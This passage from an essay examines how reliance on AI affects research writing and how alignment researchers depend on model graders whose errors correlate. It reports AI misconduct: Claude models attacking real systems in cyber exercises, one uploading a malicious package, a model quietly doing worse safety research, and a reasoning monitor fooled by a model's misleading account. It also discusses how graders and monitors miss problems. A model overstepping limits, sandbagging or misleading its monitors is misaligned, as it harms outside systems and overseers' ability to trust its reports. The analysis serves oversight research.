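The example is a limited test of AI writing because Grunewald gave Claude a one-line request, knew who had written the result, and did not compare it with a paragraph by a person. But he says that detailed instructions do not solve the problem. When Claude summarizes his meetings, it still introduces subtle errors and vagueness, even with the full transcript, a careful prompt and several examples he wrote himself. Many seem to arise because Claude misjudges what the notes' readers already know. He does not say how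 many errors there are, so it is hard to know how much they matter.

Grunewald adds that he would probably have missed most of the faults in the paragraph if he had not known the subject. He argues that if he had written it himself, he would inevitably have noticed where he was confused. It is plausible that writing exposes confusion, but it cannot supply missing evidence. He wrote the 2023 report himself, when he had little more than one news story to go on.

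### When the model supplies the topics

Grunewald also accepts AI brainstorming, as long as researchers then put their beliefs into their own words, though he is unsure whether this position is consistent. A participant in a grant-writing day on AI safety describes a case where AI brainstorming went badly. The lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT and told people who suggested others that the list was already settled. By evening, the proposal was almost identical to ChatGPT's first answer. The participant thought the ideas were about six years out of date and too focused on America for a European project, but the project won funding.

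The participant reports several similar experiences since, and a broader shift in the field towards familiar themes such as transparency and fairness. This is one person's impression, not backed by a count of proposals. A lead author could also have shut down discussion with ten ideas from a colleague. But the account suggests a gap in Grunewald's rule, because the group could have written every word of the proposal themselves and still have worked on ChatGPT's ten topics.

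### The case for drafting with a model

Stafiniak writes about philosophy alongside a full-time job. He develops ideas in conversation with Claude over several hours and publishes roughly an article a day. In an essay that names Claude as co-author, he defends this practice, arguing that without Claude, years of his thinking would have stayed in notebooks, so the choice is between AI-written articles and no articles. He also thinks that expertise can make writing harder, because an expert has to turn many connected ideas into a single line of argument, and that Claude does this well.

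Stafiniak openly accepts in the essay that a model can build a coherent case that drifts towards what its user would like to be true. He keeps some of Claude's arguments, examples and citations in his articles because he finds them interesting, even where they do not exactly match his views. This seems reasonable for a blog that labels its claims as conjectures, but it would be a serious problem in a research report, whose readers need to know which claims the author would defend.

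The essay contains a small example of the risk. Claude wrote that a friend had read the draft and challenged it, and Stafiniak left the sentence in with a note that the friend had never seen the draft. A slightly wrong account of another philosopher's position would be much easier for him to overlook than an invented event in his own life.

The economist Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, makes a more formal case, and discloses that AI helped to draft the paper. Fourie treats the development of an argument as a search among possible versions. If an author has B hours, and each version takes w hours to write and c hours to check against the evidence, the number of versions she can examine is:

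n = B / (w + c)

If she has forty hours, and each version takes seven hours to write and one to check, she can examine five versions. If a model cuts the writing to one hour per version, she can examine twenty. Even if writing took no time, checking would limit her to forty.

More versions should give her a better final argument, provided she can tell which is best and the versions differ. Suppose each version's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n independent versions then averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.83 for five and 0.95 for twenty. But if the model's twenty versions amount to only three distinct arguments, the best averages 0.75, and she would have done better with her own five. Fourie acknowledges that versions from one model are correlated, which weakens the benefit.

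Researchers who write in a second language should gain the most from AI drafting, because writing in English takes them longer for reasons unrelated to their evidence. Fourie cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors posted more papers after they apparently began using AI. The estimated increase reached 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers in English-speaking countries whose names were classified as Caucasian. These figures are uncertain because AI detectors often mistake second-language prose for AI writing. The study also dates adoption from the first month in which an author had a paper flagged, and that is more likely to be a month when the author posted many papers.

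Experiments on hiring and start-up investment provide better evidence. Access to ChatGPT made applicants' writing a less reliable guide to their quality overall, but a more reliable one for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, apparently because imperfect English had made good candidates harder to recognize.

Fourie nevertheless agrees with the critics that practice builds judgment, so using AI to improve a paper now may weaken its author's judgment later. In a trial with almost a thousand secondary-school mathematics students, access to GPT-4 raised performance by 48%, but after it was removed, those students scored 17% lower than others who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. The trial shows that AI can improve assisted performance while worsening unaided performance, though learning school mathematics is very different from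 writing a paper.

Fourie's main concern is therefore whether the model only writes the sentences or also states the problem before the researcher does. Suppose a historian finds a document that the standard explanation cannot account for. If she immediately asks a model for a draft, it will probably give her the standard explanation, and she may spend her time polishing it. If she first writes her own account, even a rough one, the model can improve her English without replacing her idea.

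A ready draft also makes it tempting to stop early. Suppose another attempt would take a researcher eight hours and improve the paper by an amount she values at ten hours of her time. She should make the attempt, but if she gives future benefits only 70% of their weight, the improvement feels worth seven hours, and she stops. Without a draft, she would have had to keep going. Fourie notes that nobody has tested this prediction on scholars.

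The two sides disagree less about second-language writers than their titles suggest. Grunewald rejects AI drafting for these writers too, but accepts AI translation of a text they wrote in their own language, preferably with disclosure. Such translation also meets Fourie's condition that the author's own account should come first.

### Whether editing takes as much thought as composing

Grunewald and Stafiniak disagree about what happens when a person edits a model's draft. If editing takes as much thought as composing, a careful editor loses little except typing practice. Stafiniak calls thinking and writing sentences "genuinely separable activities". Grunewald quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who contrasts producing a text with "nodding along" to one. Schwitzgebel argues that readers tend to accept a word that is close enough, and that experts choose words for reasons they are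 not fully aware of, so they cannot check a draft against those reasons. Fourie thinks writing and judging are fairly separate when a researcher describes a settled method, but not when they build an original argument from uncertain evidence.

Most of the evidence suggests that people usually think less when they edit. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) observes that users often accept AI text with few changes, as most participants did in the study by Röttger and colleagues. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, writers stopped forming their own ideas and started judging the assistant's. Fourie also cites older research in which engineers who saw an example design copied its flaws, even when explicitly warned about them. When word processors made revision easier, writers revised more often, but a larger share of their changes did not alter the meaning.

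These findings don't prove that editing has to be shallow. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who leaves a text unedited may have thought carefully before keeping it. Most participants in the writing experiments also had little at stake. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember material about 0.4 standard deviations better when they produce it than when they read it, but it didn't compare producing with editing, and the advantage was smaller for complex material. Expertise probably matters too, since skilled writers treat a draft as something to rework, while novices tend to preserve it.

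Grunewald concedes that very close vetting and heavy editing might be enough, but doubts that they would be much quicker than writing from scratch. If he is right, much of the time researchers save by drafting with a model is time they would have spent thinking. Stafiniak would presumably answer that the time he saves would have gone to getting started on a blank page and tracking down half-remembered references.

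Fourie proposes comparing authors who receive a generated draft first with authors who get help only after their own attempt, then testing both groups later without AI. A quicker experiment, based on Collier's example, would give researchers an outline in their own field in which two points conflict. Half would write the text themselves and half would edit a model's draft. The experimenters would then count how many in each group noticed the conflict.

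## Alignment researchers who use models to judge models

Alignment researchers look especially for failures that could do serious harm, such as a model deceiving its users or sabotaging a task. They test models for such behaviour, develop training methods to reduce it, and build monitors to catch what remains. Most of their evidence consists of transcripts of what a model wrote and did. One test can produce thousands of transcripts, so researchers leave most of the reading to model graders. A researcher who checks a grader's verdict, like one who edits a model's draft, starts from a judgment she did not form herself. But the grader's verdict is about another model, which may share the grader's weaknesses.

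### From a scenario to a finding

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a new model goes along with users' delusions. She could use an open-source tool that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bloom*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. She describes the behaviour in a paragraph or two and may add some example transcripts. A model writes a fuller account of what to look for, then invents scenarios. In one, a user might slowly reveal that he believes his neighbours can hear his thoughts.

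In Bloom, one model plays the user and the model under test replies. A grader model reads each conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed the behaviour under study. Another model then uses the grader's scores and summaries to write a report on the whole set. That report is Bloom's last step, and the researcher still has to write up her findings, perhaps with a model's help.

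| Step | Who does it | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the behaviour | Researcher | Her own words and examples |
| Writing the scenarios | Model | A sample, during a trial run |
| Holding the conversations | Two models | Raw transcripts in the trial run, few afterwards |
| Scoring the transcripts | Model grader | Scores and short summaries |
| Summarizing the scores | Model | An account of those summaries |
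| Drafting the findings | Researcher and model | A draft that relies on that account |

Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to check a sample before a full run, and Bloom lets them open any transcript they like. The table is based on the assumption that the researcher reads little of the full run because there is too much to read. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours and ran three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, producing 19,200 transcripts. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 1,600 hours. Creating and running the tests took only a few days.

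A draft can easily leave out an important case that appears in the transcripts. Suppose the tested model agrees with the deluded user for four replies, then suggests that he see a doctor, and the grader gives the conversation a 5. Bloom's main measure counts only scores of 7 or more, so this conversation passes. The reported rate is 4%, and in the draft this becomes a statement that the model "rarely" encourages delusions. A psychiatrist might have considered those four replies the most important result of the test, but the researcher would have to read the transcript to reach the same judgment, and she would have no particular reason to open it.

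The results also depend on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues gave some models artificial quirks to see whether Bloom would find them. One quirk raised the average score by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six when other models did. A researcher who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely had the quirk.

Other evaluations give people more control over the first step. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, people wrote roughly 1,150 scenario descriptions by hand. An investigator model uses them to run 2,300 sessions with each model under test, and a separate grader scores the results on about 30 aspects of behaviour. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, the graders also pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to review. The reviewers see the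 raw transcripts and can reject false alarms, but they see only what the graders selected, so they will not come across problems the graders overlooked.

### How often two checks fail together

Suppose a grader and a human reviewer each miss 10% of the real problems in a set of transcripts. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. More generally, if the grader misses a share g, the human misses a share h, and the correlation between their misses is r, then:

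share that both miss = gh + r√(g(1 − g)h(1 − h))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from errors that tend to occur together. With g and h at 0.1 and r at 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 real problems, 55 would get past both checks instead of 10. The human would miss 55% of the problems the grader missed.

Reading the grader's summary first can create such a correlation. Suppose the researcher, like the grader, would miss 10% of problems by herself, but adopts the grader's verdict in half of the cases where they disagree. She now overlooks some problems she would have caught and catches equally many she would have overlooked, so she still misses 10%, but the correlation between her misses and the grader's is 0.5. When both have the same miss rate, the correlation created this way always equals the share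 of disagreements in which she adopts the grader's verdict. Participants in the experiment on judging faces switched to the AI system's answer about a third of the time. If the researcher did the same, 4% of problems would get past both checks.

She would have trouble noticing this, because she is as accurate as before. Her agreement with the grader on real problems has also risen from 82% to 91%. If her team used her labels to validate the grader, the grader would look better than it is.

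Some correlation would remain even if she never saw the grader's verdict, because some problems are hard for everybody. If half of the problems are so obvious that nobody misses them, and the grader and the human each independently miss 20% of the rest, each misses 10% overall. But they both miss the same 2% of problems, twice the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

More problems escape when people read only the transcripts that a grader has flagged, because a problem then escapes if either the grader or the human fails. If the grader misses 10% of problems and the human wrongly dismisses 10% of the remaining 90%, 19% escape. Human review can still remove false alarms in such a system, but it can't catch the problems the grader missed.

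### Graders and their own answers

Researchers have known for some years that models tend to favour their own output when grading. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a test in which eight models answered medical questions and ranked all the answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. Even the two weakest models, whose answers came first less than 1% of the time, favoured their own. Knowing who had written each answer did not explain the effect.

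Some apparent self-preference is just guesswork. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and will often pick its own wrong one by chance. To separate guesswork from real self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a grader's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced it with an equally bad answer from a different model. If the grader picks the replacement just as often, it has no special preference for its own work.

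Across nine datasets and 16 models, this kind of uncertainty accounted for on average 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. But some preference remained. Google's Gemma 2, for example, was 22.9 percentage points more likely to vote for its own inferior answers to general requests than for other models' inferior answers. Guesswork is also a poor explanation for the whole medical result, because a grader that ranked answers at random would move its own weak answers up the list but its strong ones down.

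Labels can affect a model's judgment as much as the text does. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models assessed sets of story constraints, which show no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the models had no information about who had selected a set. When the sets were labeled, the models gave higher scores to those labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

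Anthropic ran a similar check by telling its models that Claude had written certain transcripts. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for the earlier Haiku 4.5. The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong sign that graders favoured their own family of models. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted when graders worked through a fixed list of criteria, and that it was stronger for answers a grader recognized as its own.

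Self-preference therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the model, and hiding the author's name is an easy way to remove part of it. A more serious problem for alignment research is that a grader may overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one. Researchers cannot detect this by changing the label on a transcript.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy for self-preference is to use a different company's model as the grader. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. To measure how similar two models' mistakes are, they started from an older measure. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their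 similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take into account how much probability each model gave to each answer.

Nine graders then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam-style questions, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' real accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

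In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion from a larger sample of over 350 models. When two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting to people too.

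Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because a wrong answer that both models gave counted as correct. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, which lost marks for answering correctly where the grader had been wrong. Alignment researchers may increasingly need to grade models that are more capable than the grader, and these results suggest that they cannot assume the grader will recognize what the stronger model has done.

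The pattern holds for recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had graders choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula above, two graders that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong 4.8% of the time, about seven times the 0.64% expected if they were independent. The measured ratio was 7.7. A panel of ten weaker graders, built from five models with downloadable weights, had an average correlation of only 0.21, but even so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders.

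The three leading models did much worse on 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, averaging 71% accuracy with a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so combining them didn't help. A mixed panel of eleven leading and weaker models was right 71% of the time, although its members were less accurate on average. On the general benchmark, however, the three leading models beat the mixed panel 93% to 92%. Adding weaker but different graders may therefore help mainly where the best graders are unreliable, though 300 pairs are too few to be sure.

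Errors in the human labels could explain some of the high correlations. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and two graders are each actually right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors. When a label is wrong, both graders will usually disagree with it, and the researchers will record a shared error. Each grader would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46 between them. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference to their estimate for the ten weaker graders, but those graders were wrong so often that a few bad labels could not matter much. For the most accurate graders, the true correlation may be well below 0.56.

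Even graders with a different design make similar errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two models that choose among fixed answers and write no text. They took the wrong answers in which these models were most confident and checked how ordinary language models had judged the same cases. The language models had made the same error in 96% of cases for one model and 86.5% for the other, compared with about half expected if the errors were unrelated. On criteria with several levels, such as the quality of an essay, the graders agreed with one another more than with people. Most of the graders were stricter than the human raters, so some of what counts as error here may be a difference in standards. The study used essays, answers and dialogues rather than tests of dangerous behaviour.

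These results weaken the common practice of checking a grader with a second model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 240 responses from each model for alignment. To validate the scores, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rescore 100 responses. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what graders overlook, used a small model to match the graders' complaints to known errors and a second model to check the matches. It states that no person read the verdicts. A second model can reveal careless or random mistakes. But if two models each miss 10% of problems with a correlation of 0.5, the second will also miss more than half of the problems the first missed.

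### When a model helps to test itself

In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model to debug the software that runs the model's own evaluations, records its responses and computes its scores. Staff had also used the model to analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

Anthropic itself pointed out that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it. It thought the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous and coherent goals of its own, and because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce models with such goals. It added that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand, and that it was developing ways to reduce the risk.

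The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence against dangerous goals came from evaluations that Opus 4.6 may have helped to repair. Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals from its testers. The company's separate report on sabotage risk includes this claim, and METR (2026) lists it among those it examined in an outside review. METR also drew on its own tests of the model, which makes the argument less circular.

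A model can distort its own evaluation without bad intentions. Engineers usually look for a bug when a result seems wrong, so in a test for sabotage they will soon notice one that produces false alarms, and the model can help fix it. If a bug hides real sabotage, the result is reassuring and nobody has a reason to investigate. Engineers who ask the model whether the code looks right then depend on it to find a fault they have not noticed. Its help may also be worse than it appears, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

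In the article *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the increasing automation of model evaluation. Mowshowitz complains that Claude models did most of the evaluation in the system card with little or no human supervision, even when people had noticed something strange. Mowshowitz objects more to the testing than to the release, and would probably have accepted the release after proper tests. The article also quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

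The same system card shows why the staff's judgment matters more as models improve. Anthropic's standard tests could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools. People who work with Claude every day know its weaknesses well, but they are also more exposed to its influence than almost anyone else.

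Models now also comment on finished assessments. Another system card from Anthropic has a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment. Such a review could catch omissions and inconsistencies, but it is not an outside opinion.

### An error that staff and a monitor shared

In a case investigated later in 2026, people and a model both accepted the same misleading account. Anthropic had discovered that several Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

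In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. After a longer analysis, the company concluded that this reasoning was biased and that there had been considerable evidence that the internet was real. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

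Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind, which checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Had it been running at the time, its verdict would have matched the staff's first conclusion and appeared to confirm it.

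One incident cannot show how often this happens. The staff had been trying to disclose the attacks quickly, and they later corrected the mistake, partly by editing the evidence in the transcripts and rerunning the model from those points. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. At least for this model, the evidence was easier to judge without the accompanying explanation.

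### The case for model graders

The best argument for using models as graders is that there is too much material for people to read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 767,000 hours, or nearly 400 years of full-time work. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

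An imperfect grader that reads every transcript can easily find more problems than perfect reviewers who read very few. If a collection contains 1,000 problems, a grader that misses 10% of them will find 900, while a team that never makes mistakes but only has time for a random 1% of the transcripts will find about ten. However, a grader can't find problems in transcripts it never receives. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, and the agent missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff discovered this set, which contained one of the four incidents, only when they were collecting transcripts for METR.

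Graders can also be very consistent. Gupta and colleagues had several models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, but GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Consistent scores make it easier to compare this year's model with last year's. But a consistent grader also repeats its mistakes, so running it several times doesn't help catch them.

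People are not a perfect standard either. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) studied how instructions to pursue profit affect models' behaviour. Two people and a panel of models each classified the same 100 responses, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The most important distinction for the study was whether a response was permissive. On that distinction, the two people scored 0.68 with each other, while the panel scored 0.71 with one of them and 0.81 with the other. By this measure, replacing one of the people with the panel would not have reduced agreement.

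Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scores of 11 graders. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, meaning it put the transcripts in nearly the same order. It agreed with people most at the top and bottom of the scale, where agreement matters most for deciding whether a behaviour is present. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, only about three each. Gupta and colleagues also note that they refined the grader's instructions by studying the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models.

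A sample of this size gives researchers little information about rare and serious failures. Suppose ten of the 40 transcripts show serious misbehaviour and the grader generally misses 10% of such cases. There is a 35% chance that it will catch all ten, in which case the researchers will see no sign of a problem. Human labels are useful for this purpose only if people write them before seeing the grader's scores.

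Researchers can test a grader without human labels by planting a known problem in the model it grades. Gupta and colleagues instructed ten models to show a particular quirk, hid the instructions from the grader, and compared the scores with those of ordinary models. Bloom's scores separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers could confirm that the grader was right only by reading the transcripts, which showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. Planted quirks are a fairly easy test, though, since a model instructed to misbehave may do so more openly than one whose training went wrong.

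Model graders can find faults in their own developers' models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic begins its summary of the alignment results with the automated audit, which found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in an earlier model. A grader that shares some of a model's blind spots can still detect a change for the worse if it can recognize the new kinds of problems.

### The researchers themselves

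The studies of graders in this section tested models, and sometimes compared them with a few human labellers. None measured whether alignment researchers who rely on graders still judge independently, or whether they now tend to miss the same problems as one another. A fairly simple study could have researchers review transcripts with planted problems, some before reading a grader's verdict and others after, and directly measure how often they miss the same problems as the grader.

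Until then, the best evidence comes from similar groups. Software engineers who had used an AI assistant did worse on questions about finding errors in code. Many ICLR reviewers work in machine learning, as alignment researchers do, and some seem to have let a model judge the papers as well as write the reviews. Latent persuasion shifted the opinions of members of the public, mostly without their noticing.

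Alignment researchers have some protection that these groups lacked, because they expect models to make mistakes and sometimes to mislead, and their job is to look for such failures. Researchers did this well when they corrected the July report, but the correction took weeks of extra analysis, which a team cannot do for every result. Most of the graders' verdicts are also about routine transcripts, which researchers have less reason to suspect. Graders probably influence alignment researchers to some extent, but the evidence from other groups is too indirect to show whether the correlation is closer to 0.1 or to 0.5.

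Correlation between researchers could matter even more than correlation between one researcher and her grader. Bloom and Petri are free and save small groups a lot of engineering. If many groups adopt them with the same recommended graders, a problem those graders overlook may be missing from all their results. Repeating another group's evaluation with the same grader can show whether the score is stable, but probably not whether the grader was wrong.

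## Trials of working methods that protect independent thinking

Warnings did not stop biased writing assistants from shifting people's opinions, so researchers have tried changing how people work with a model. In the trials so far, people had to start without the model, state a position, make a plan or hear both sides of an argument. Most participants were members of the public who took part online in a single session, and no trial tested researchers working in their own field.

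### Starting without the model

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether it matters when people use a model. They asked 393 American adults to imagine they sat on a city council. A company that had contaminated the water was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits, and participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept. They had seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes. Depending on their group, they could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, citing documents and judging how far to trust them, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition. Afterwards, participants summarized as many of the documents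 as they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot did worst, and many of them hardly used it. Among people given 30 minutes, those who started alone did better. The comparison between the first-third and last-third groups is especially useful because both had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, so only the order differed.

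*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial as evidence that starting alone preserves critical thinking and memory and improves quality when people have enough time, but the results are less firm than that. The reversal between 10 and 30 minutes was statistically significant, but at 30 minutes no two groups differed significantly in essay score. The difference is clearer when groups are combined. The two groups that started alone scored about 1.2 points higher than the two that started with the chatbot, with a margin of error of about 0.8, judging by the reported standard errors. Zhi and colleagues did not report this comparison. For memory, the only statistically significant difference was between people who never had the chatbot and people who always had it.

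Late access also did not raise scores above those of people who worked entirely alone, but it did make essays less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added an average of about two arguments in its favour, all of which the chatbot had mentioned. This is a benefit of using a model as a critic, but people who ask the same model what they have missed may all add the same points. The trial did not measure how much the essays differed from one another.

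The order of work might matter because researchers who write down their own view first can compare the AI's later suggestion with it. The researcher reviewing blood-pressure drugs had no such view when she edited her model's draft, so she could only judge whether it sounded reasonable.

Participants' behavior fits this explanation. Among people who started alone, having 30 minutes instead of 10 added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them. Among people who started with the chatbot, the extra time added almost none. People who started with the chatbot also opened fewer documents while writing. Most of them had used it to summarize or check the documents and had not asked it for an essay, so even this modest use may have set the direction of their work. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between groups, which suggests that people would not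 notice the effect.

Starting without AI may also help later. Kewenig and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wong and Qiu in which students who produced ideas before consulting ChatGPT did no better at first, but gained the most on a later task without it.

### Contributing before the model will draft

People may not use a fixed delay to think, so in *Who Thinks First?*, a Google DeepMind study, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool that would draft text only after the user had written a position and a supporting claim. Until then, its chatbot would discuss the essay and offer guidance but not write it.

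The trial included 398 adults in five countries, who wrote at least 200 words on the four-day working week using summaries of four studies. One group used this tool, a second had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a third wrote unaided. Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages about the same studies. Half contained an error in reporting the evidence or in reasoning from it.

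People who had to contribute first spent 28.0 minutes on the essay, compared with 23.3 for those with the ordinary chatbot, and reported more effort. They then judged the passages in 17.4 minutes rather than 22.2, so the total time was almost the same. On average, text copied from the AI made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% in the ordinary chatbot group.

People who had contributed first judged the passages no more accurately overall and felt no more ownership of their essays. When they spotted an error, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the chatbot group. But across all the flawed passages, they spotted and correctly identified 44% of the errors, compared with 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody rated the quality of the essays.

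Su and colleagues suggest that people judged the passages faster because they had already done more of the thinking while writing. If so, people who wrote unaided should also have been fast, but they took 21.0 minutes, nearly as long as the chatbot group. The guidance may therefore have mattered more than the requirement to contribute. Fewer than half of the people who had earned drafting help asked for it, even after the tool offered it.

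The researchers also tried to separate the effect of contributing from the effect of waiting. They recruited another group whose drafting help unlocked on a timer that copied the delays of people in the first group. These participants did about as well as the first group at judging the passages but took 2.9 minutes longer. This comparison is weak because the researchers recruited the second group separately, and a software fault kept 14 of its 94 members from receiving drafting help on schedule.

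This trial measured variety as the average squared distance between each essay's vector and the centre of its group. Variety was 0.179 for unaided writers, 0.187 for those who contributed first and 0.188 for those with the ordinary chatbot, so neither tool made essays more alike. A hundred essays written entirely by the model scored only 0.065. Evidently, people who use a model for part of an essay lose less variety than the model's own output would suggest.

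However, a group can stay as varied as before and still shift in one direction, and averaging across people can't remove a shared shift. On the dimension that best separated the essays, the chatbot group's average lay about a quarter of the way from the unaided essays to the model's, compared with less than a tenth of the way for people who had contributed first. This analysis was exploratory, and the shift may partly reflect pasted wording rather than opinions.

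### Planning before the model drafts

Kewenig and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, tested a tool that made people plan. When a user requested a text, the tool asked about the text's message, readers and purpose, then offered choices about the analysis, structure and issues to consider. The researchers had 297 American adults write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3. About half had the planning questions for the first brief, and nobody had them for the second.

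A model graded the briefs on a four-point scale. Those written with the planning questions scored 0.09 points higher, or about 0.29 standard deviations, and the same people still scored about 0.21 standard deviations higher on the second brief. Human raters read 107 of the briefs and found a larger difference of more than 0.4 points on both briefs. But they saw the original formatting, and the planned briefs had more headings, so presentation may explain part of the gap.

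The first brief took 27.8 minutes with the questions and 16.4 without them. People who answered them found the AI less helpful, felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load. On the second brief, the groups took about the same time, and people who had planned earlier gave the model clearer instructions. Although the best briefs earned a bonus, 40% of all participants largely pasted in the wording of the task.

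Three days later, 65% of those who had planned could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half answered this follow-up, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Naming the topic is also a low standard, since someone can remember writing about hybrid work but none of the reasons for the recommendation.

These results show that planning can improve work done with a model, but not that it makes people's judgments more independent. The model generated the choices in the planning panels, so people were partly choosing among its ways of framing the problem. If many researchers used such a tool, their plans could become more alike even as each plan improved. Kewenig and colleagues did not test this or preregister the study.

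### Deciding before seeing the advice

Much of this work builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The study borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine, a step such as a checklist or pause that interrupts a quick judgment and makes people think. Its 199 participants, from an American website for small paid jobs, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for three quarters of the meals.

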